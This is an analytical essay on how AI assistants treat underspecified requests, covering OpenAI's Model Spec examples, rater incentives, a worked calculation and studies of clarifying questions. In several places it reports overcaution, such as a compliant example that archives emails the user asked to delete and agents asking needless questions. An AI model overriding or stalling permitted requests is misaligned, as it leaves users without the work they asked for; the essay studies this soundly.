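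In one example from the October 2025 version, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London, giving the dates, the area and the departure airport but no budget or preference about non-stop flights. In the compliant reply, the assistant proposes non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit, lists the other bookings, and asks the user to confirm everything at once instead of asking about each missing detail separately. OpenAI also warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything.

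In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters "I don't read" and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. The compliant reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This is strict, since the user asked for deletion. Elsewhere, the same version allows the assistant to take actions that are "logically necessary" for a request without approval, as long as it tells the user, and deleting the emails seems to qualify. The rule on side effects has more authority, so it presumably takes precedence, but the two passages could easily lead raters to opposite verdicts.

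### Fewer questions in chat, more caution in action

The October 2025 version adds that the assistant should first try to fill the gap from the context or from trusted sources, such as files and web pages, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. It drops February's remark that asking "can often lead to a better response". It also now tells the assistant to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" wants, and to avoid unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions. This assumption resembles InstructGPT's "infer intention" and has the same weakness for the currency request, since the average person's currency depends on the country.

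For agents, the same version favors caution. If the user's goals are unclear, the assistant should minimize the irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. If the user may have left out a "not", it should ask for confirmation before doing anything potentially costly. It should also ask before following instructions it finds in files or on web pages if the user might have intended them but they could have serious side effects. In less serious cases it may act on its best guess, provided it will "loudly call out the assumption" in the final answer.

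According to OpenAI's summaries, the next two updates dealt with matters other than underspecified prompts. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, a related but different problem. For example, a question about the king of France in 1950 has a clear meaning but wrongly assumes that France had a king then.

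The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec is dated October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. It is unconfirmed whether the rule on clarifying questions survived unchanged. In 2025 that rule came just before the section on expressing uncertainty, so the removal of style rules may not have affected it.

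Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. That would make the guidance less useful for unclear requests, where the rule is to weigh drawbacks and readers learn how to balance them mostly from the examples.

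Greater use of memory should reduce the need for questions, but it adds guesses that users may not notice. An assistant that remembers a user's years in Tokyo might still convert 50,000 from yen long after the user has moved to Toronto. Memory also makes rating harder. The San Francisco roster is compliant only if the assistant remembers that the user is a fan, and a rater who sees only the question and the answer can't tell whether it does.

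OpenAI has also addressed this problem in its products. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan before it answers, so that the user can redirect it midway. A plan that begins with "convert from euros" lets the user correct the currency, as a clarifying question would, but without delaying the answer. In the same month, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasing phrases such as "If you want…". The change seems welcome, though a rater looking for such phrases could mark down the closing invitation in the Rochester example.

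### Whether raters or graders use the Model Spec

In 2024, OpenAI said it intended AI trainers to use the Model Spec, which is the clearest evidence that it wanted raters to work from the document. It added that it would explore how far models could learn from the document directly. In the overview of the February 2025 version, OpenAI described most of the text as "direct instructions to the model" and wrote, without mentioning raters, that it was training its models to follow these principles.

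OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec and evaluates them against it. The Model Spec is written primarily for people, and OpenAI lists its employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. The list doesn't mention raters, though some could fall under those headings. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that different behaviors often require different training techniques. It is therefore unclear from the article whether a rater comparing two answers in 2026 has the Model Spec, a private guideline derived from it, or something else, and how much of the training on unclear requests depends on raters at all.

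The Model Spec's use in evaluation is better documented. In February 2025, OpenAI described a new set of prompts, produced with help from models and human experts, for testing how well models follow each of its principles. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a broader suite, which tries to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. A person or a model has to decide whether each answer complies, so graders of some kind do apply the Model Spec. But they are measuring a model's behavior, not producing the ratings that train it. With so few examples per assertion, the suite probably can't show much about when a model guesses and when it asks.

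The Model Spec would make an incomplete labeling guideline. OpenAI's own standard is that a good rule lets one reader write an answer that another recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule. The Model Spec's examples meet this standard, but its instruction to weigh drawbacks often won't, because two careful raters can disagree about how much an extra turn matters.

The labels "compliant" and "violation" also apply to single answers, while a preference comparison requires ranking answers against each other. Both a question and a comprehensive answer are acceptable for the Giants, so a rater who saw one of each would have no basis for choosing. The section on expressing uncertainty does rank answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Since OpenAI counts unclear intent as a source of uncertainty,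 a rater could apply this ranking to the currency request, treating "From which currency?" as no answer. The question would then rank below a euro figure if the user meant euros and above it otherwise. As with LAION's similar ranking rule, the rater doesn't know which the user meant. The ranking also doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, so a rater can't use it to decide whether a 60% chance of being right is worth taking.

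### Mercury, Sam and the 50,000 under the Model Spec

Under the October 2025 wording, "Tell me about Mercury" is closest to the Rochester example. The planet is the most likely reading, so the assistant should describe it and offer to cover the metal or the god too. Replying only "The planet, the metal or the god?" would probably be a violation, although Sparrow's rules and LAION's guidelines allowed it. A rater who thinks no reading is dominant could follow the Giants example instead and accept either the question or a reply that covers all three.

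For the birthday message, the general rule and the nearest example lead to different replies. Under the rule, the assistant would write a short draft and offer to personalize it, because a poor draft does little harm. The Valentine's card example suggests asking about Sam first. The wording is a small reason to treat the two requests differently, since a user who says "help me write" invites a conversation and one who says "write" asks for a finished text. OpenAI also recommends starting the task while asking questions where feasible, so a plain draft followed by one question about Sam is probably the safest reply. The draft should not call Sam a great guy, since OpenAI marks it as a violation in another example to refer to a user's nurse as "her" when the user never mentioned the nurse's sex.

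For "Convert 50,000 to dollars", the assistant should first look for a currency in the conversation, its memory or any files it has. If it finds yen, it should convert from yen and state the assumption. If it finds nothing, giving only a figure would be a guess without any context, as with the San Francisco roster. The assistant should instead ask, or give figures for a few common currencies and invite a correction. It is less clear how to rate an answer that begins "Assuming you mean euros". The default allows such an answer unless the request is too ambiguous to attempt, and a rater could reasonably decide that this one is because there are so many possible currencies.

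The assessment changes if the assistant has access to a bank account, because the same words are then an order to exchange money. If the account holds only yen and US dollars, the request includes everything the assistant needs to make the exchange. If it also holds euros and pounds, the assistant could guess wrong and sell the wrong currency, and changing it back would mean fees and perhaps a worse rate. OpenAI uses financial transactions as an example of actions that are hard to reverse, so in this case the assistant should ask first.

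## Whether preference ratings reward guessing or asking

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user a question. Preference comparisons can push the assistant toward guessing even when every rater judges carefully. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how.

### One guess against one question

The rule for an assistant that cleans up a desktop also applies to answers in chat. If a guess is right with probability p, a right guess is worth 1, a wrong one −h and asking 1 − c, then asking is better whenever

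(1 − p)(1 + h) > c

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by how much worse it is than a right one.

Suppose 70% of the people who type "Convert 50,000 to dollars" mean euros, so a guess of euros has a probability p of 0.7 of being right. Let a right answer be worth 1, with a penalty h of 0.5 for a wrong guess and a penalty c of 0.2 for asking first. Guessing is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, and asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.80, so the assistant should ask.

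But raters may see only one turn and interpret the request as users do. If they then prefer the euro figure only when it fits their own interpretation, 70% choose it. By the formula given for Meta's raters, a standard reward model then scores the figure about 0.85 higher than the question (ln(0.7/0.3)), regardless of how much damage a wrong figure does.

A gap of 0.85 accurately reflects a 70–30 split among raters, but an assistant trained to maximize its score has a reason to guess every time, not 70% of the time. Majority voting makes this worse. If three such raters judge each comparison and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the guess wins 78% of the time and the gap grows to about 1.29.

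Some of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful. A rater who notices that the request names no currency may prefer a clarifying question even if they had euros in mind. A rater who meant yen may still prefer a tidy figure to a reply with no answer. The calculation also assumes that users always answer the question clearly.

If a rule credited asking, and 29% of the raters who would have chosen the figure followed it and chose the question instead, the two replies would be about level. Any further compliance would favor the question. With the same values of h and c, though, guessing is better once p passes about 0.87. A rule that always favored questions would therefore lead raters to choose the question when guessing is better, on requests that nearly everyone means the same way.

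### Questions in preference data

If raters favor guesses, questions should be rarer in preferred answers than in rejected ones. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reported this pattern in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, where 13.77% of preferred answers contained a question, against 18.35% of rejected ones. But UltraFeedback's preferences came from an AI judge rather than human raters. The researchers counted questions of any kind, which would include polite offers of further help. They also give 18.35% as the rate for the whole dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a lower rate among preferred answers.

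They then trained a version of the open model Mistral 7B on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations between real people. The human supporters asked for clarification in 3.05% of their messages. The model did so in 0.47% before preference training and 0.93% after it, with overlapping margins of error. Its timing clearly got worse. Across ten versions of the model saved during preference training, agreement with the human supporters about when to ask for clarification tended to fall as training increased (a correlation of −0.78). So this experiment is better evidence that preference training led the model to ask at the wrong moments than that it led the model to ask less.

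*Diverging Preferences*, from October 2024, examines two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters favored different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts played a part in 20% and 22% of these disagreements, respectively, about half as many as differences over length did. One such prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to a database program. It drew two answers based on reasonable readings, one that introduced itself as a server and one that displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

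Reward models' scores changed little when raters split this way. One type, which predicts raters' scores rather than their choices, put the chosen answer 1.57 points above the rejected one when HelpSteer2's raters agreed. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34 points. A reward model like this would favor one answer to the currency request more strongly than the calculation assumes.

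The same researchers had an AI judge score replies to underspecified prompts out of 10. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark that also uses an AI judge, they found six underspecified prompts where some model had replied with a question, and that reply lost in five of them. Six cases are too few to prove much, and people may judge differently, as the study of 100 ambiguous questions discussed alongside OpenAssistant suggests.

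### Giving raters what they lack

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also from October 2024, simulated the later turn that a rater of single replies doesn't see. The researchers used questions people had typed into Google, for which annotators had found one or more acceptable answers. Each answer represented a simulated user who wanted it. When the assistant asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the assistant then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted.

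The researchers trained assistants to prefer high-scoring questions. For comparison, they trained others with a reward model built from 3.8 million ordinary single-turn preferences. The F1 scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how well the answers matched those the users wanted:

| Assistant | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
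| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences based on the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead added 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-turn preferences. But the single-turn reward model only ranked clarifying questions against one another, so the result suggests that single-turn preferences do not separate useful questions from useless ones well. It does not show that raters prefer guesses to questions, a claim the researchers call speculation.

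The simulated users may also have exaggerated the benefit of asking. For Llama 3, asking raised the score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on unambiguous questions, which have a single answer and need no clarification. The simulated users knew the answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still have given hints. Someone looking up a fact usually can't give such hints.

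When the assistants could choose between asking and answering, they asked about 60% of the time. The Llama 2 assistant had an F1 score of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for one that asked equally often but at random. The training seems to have taught the assistant what to ask much better than when to ask.

Raters may also not know what the user meant. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave some raters that information. They sampled 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test models, and three AI models agreed that 1,881 of these needed more context. For each of those, they generated context in the form of follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Some raters saw only the prompt and two responses. Others also saw the context and checked both responses against it before choosing.

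When human raters judged answers written without the context, seeing the context raised their agreement by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on which models had written the answers. None of these increases was statistically significant. Human raters preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o with or without the context, but AI judges preferred Gemini by 53% to 39% without it and GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it.

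Malaviya and colleagues did not compare guesses with clarifying questions. Their method would give raters the advantage that Meta's raters had when judging responses to their own prompts, but if every judgment counted equally, the results still would not reflect how much harm a wrong guess does.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) looked more than one turn ahead and used longer tasks. An AI model played a user who wanted help editing a document, writing code or solving a math problem. The reward for a reply was the average value of the conversations that might follow it. That value combined task success with an AI judge's score for engagement, minus a penalty for length.

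The best version of the model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, solved 16.5% of the math problems, compared with 11.0% for the original. Instructing the original to ask questions raised its score only to 12.5%, and it sometimes asked unnecessary ones. In a separate comparison on document editing, rewards that accounted for later turns also worked better than rewards for the immediate reply. Engagement improved too, partly because the training rewarded it directly.

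Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time with the new model than with ordinary ones. An assistant can therefore ask questions without slowing its users down. But the model also volunteered suggestions, so its questions may explain only part of the improvement.

### How often assistants ask

In March 2025, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* reported on logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. Users asked for clarification in 6% of turns and the AI assistants in 2%. Human assistants in the MultiWOZ dataset also asked in 2% of turns, so a low rate alone does not show that training has made AI assistants too ready to guess. But the AI assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants in MultiWOZ. In some of these longer replies,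 the AI may have covered several readings of a request instead of asking which one the user meant.

The researchers also built a test from 1,740 opening messages by real users. Depending on the message, the right response was to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question, or do neither. Leading models of 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on 2% of those that needed one.

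These scores depend on disputable labels. Another model selected the messages by predicting, from the opening message alone, how the user would continue. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance, though the researchers kept only the cases it had predicted correctly. One of the messages labeled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?" Many people who ask that would be happy with a list of common causes.

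Preference training can also push a model toward asking questions. *It Depends* (2025) trained a model on preferences that included 30 cases of plainly ambiguous user questions. The model's replies then shifted significantly toward clarifying and hedging in every language tested, and the paper recommended adding more examples where a direct answer is right. The content of the preferences may therefore matter more than the training method.

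Su and Cardie found that models in 2026 still typically answered factual questions directly more than 95% of the time, including questions that the same models could correctly label as ambiguous. Models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given context, and the drop was appropriately larger for unambiguous questions. A model that can detect ambiguity but doesn't ask probably lacks an incentive to ask. Raters could be responsible for that, but Su and Cardie's results can't separate the raters' influence from the rest of training.

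Instructing a model to ask clarifying questions is unreliable. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. One of the two training rewards they propose compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. Suppose the model asks which currency an amount is in, and the reply "yen" raises a reference model's probability for the right dollar figure from 0.2 to 0.9. The reward is ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. "Could you tell me more?" gets little reward if the reply doesn't name a currency.

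The other reward is positive or negative depending on whether asking suits the request, based on a label that marks the request as ambiguous or clear. This turns a rule that credits asking into a number, but someone still has to label each request, which takes the same judgment that LAION's and DeepMind's guidelines left to raters with the word "unclear".

### The case against asking

*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 underspecified software tasks. Asking too many questions could make the user do more work without improving the result, because the replies filled the agent's context with irrelevant or unusable information. A small model the researchers trained to ask better questions matched OpenAI's GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer.

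Pu and colleagues argue that an agent should ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption, which is the same comparison as in the calculation. Newer benchmarks try to measure whether models do this. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, which penalizes both needless questions and failures to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whether a model asks useful questions and stops at the right time, and finds that models with high accuracy don't always do this well. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning step, came closer to the ideal than any other model except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

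Such a score has to include a penalty for asking questions, and the size of that penalty affects which models look good. Dutta and colleagues scaled down the penalty for irrelevant questions because the full penalty would have favored making assumptions. This seems sensible, but a user in a hurry might want the full penalty.

An experiment with 180 people offers more direct evidence on how users react to questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each person three everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Each request stated three requirements, for example installation within a week, and left three preferences open, for example whether the person would install the lock themselves. The assistant asked half the participants about two of the open preferences before answering, and answered the rest immediately. Two of the three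 answers each person received broke a stated requirement.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied than those who had not, at 5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and felt better understood. They seldom found the questions a burden. After receiving a response, they asked for a change based on personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for the other group, so the questions had prevented some later corrections.

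But they also checked the answers less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 81 seconds for the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted more of the correct answers too, 76% compared with 61%. They were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about.

Single-turn ratings may give clarifying questions too little credit because raters don't see what the questions lead to. Raters would see this if they answered the question and then judged the completed conversation, but they might also give the question too much credit, overlooking faults in the final answer because the assistant had consulted them.

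One part of the experiment's design favored asking questions. When the assistant didn't ask about a preference, the researchers chose one of two options at random, so the answer matched what the person wanted only about half the time. A real assistant could often do better by guessing the more common preference.

A stated assumption can be better than either a silent guess or a question. In the calculation, suppose the reply begins "Assuming you mean euros", and users who meant another currency notice the assumption with probability v. Those who notice lose c by correcting the assistant, and the others suffer the damage h. The reply is then worth 0.55 + 0.39v, which exceeds the 0.80 for asking if users catch more than about 64% of wrong assumptions.

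It is uncertain whether raters would notice the assumption. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants who had answered no questions requested changes to only 43% of the faulty paragraphs. However, those faults were in answers of about 200 words, and an assumption in the opening words should be easier to spot.

Reward models may undervalue replies that state an assumption, such as "Assuming you mean euros." *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to the beginning of answers and found that all the reward models it tested significantly preferred direct but wrong answers to hedged ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained uncertainty. This kind of bias could help explain why Sparrow said "I don't know" less often on BBQ after training. The bias may be weaker against "Assuming you mean euros," which states a condition and does not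 express doubt about the arithmetic.

### Unsettled preferences and the wording of guidelines

The calculation assumes that raters know which reply they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings used in RLHF often don't reflect settled preferences. Within each of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

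The researchers then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given an identical exchange clearly different scores. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. Since they chose these cases for their inconsistent scores, the result doesn't show that most ratings are meaningless.

In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful various prompts are. The less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency did not simply average out. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce better reward models.

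They did not study clarifying questions, but few people are likely to have a settled view on whether a reply should ask "From which currency?" or give a euro figure. Raters without one might go by whatever the guideline has just brought to mind, and a single sentence in it could then change many ratings. Or they might skim the guideline and choose the reply that looks more complete.

None of these experiments varies only the guideline's wording. Malaviya and colleagues come closest, but when they changed the task they also gave raters new facts and an extra checking step. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey in which about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent items, but they slightly reworded the items, not the instructions for rating them.

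A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a guideline's wording changes which reply raters prefer. Researchers would show all raters the same requests, each with two replies to choose from, a guess and a clarifying question. A random half of the raters would get a guideline with one extra sentence, such as LAION's instruction to ask when a request is unclear. If that sentence raised the share of raters choosing the question from 30% to 40%, a study with about 350 raters per group, each making one judgment, would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 700 or so judgments are far fewer than the more than one million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The test should also include clear requests, to check whether the extra sentence makes raters favor unnecessary questions.
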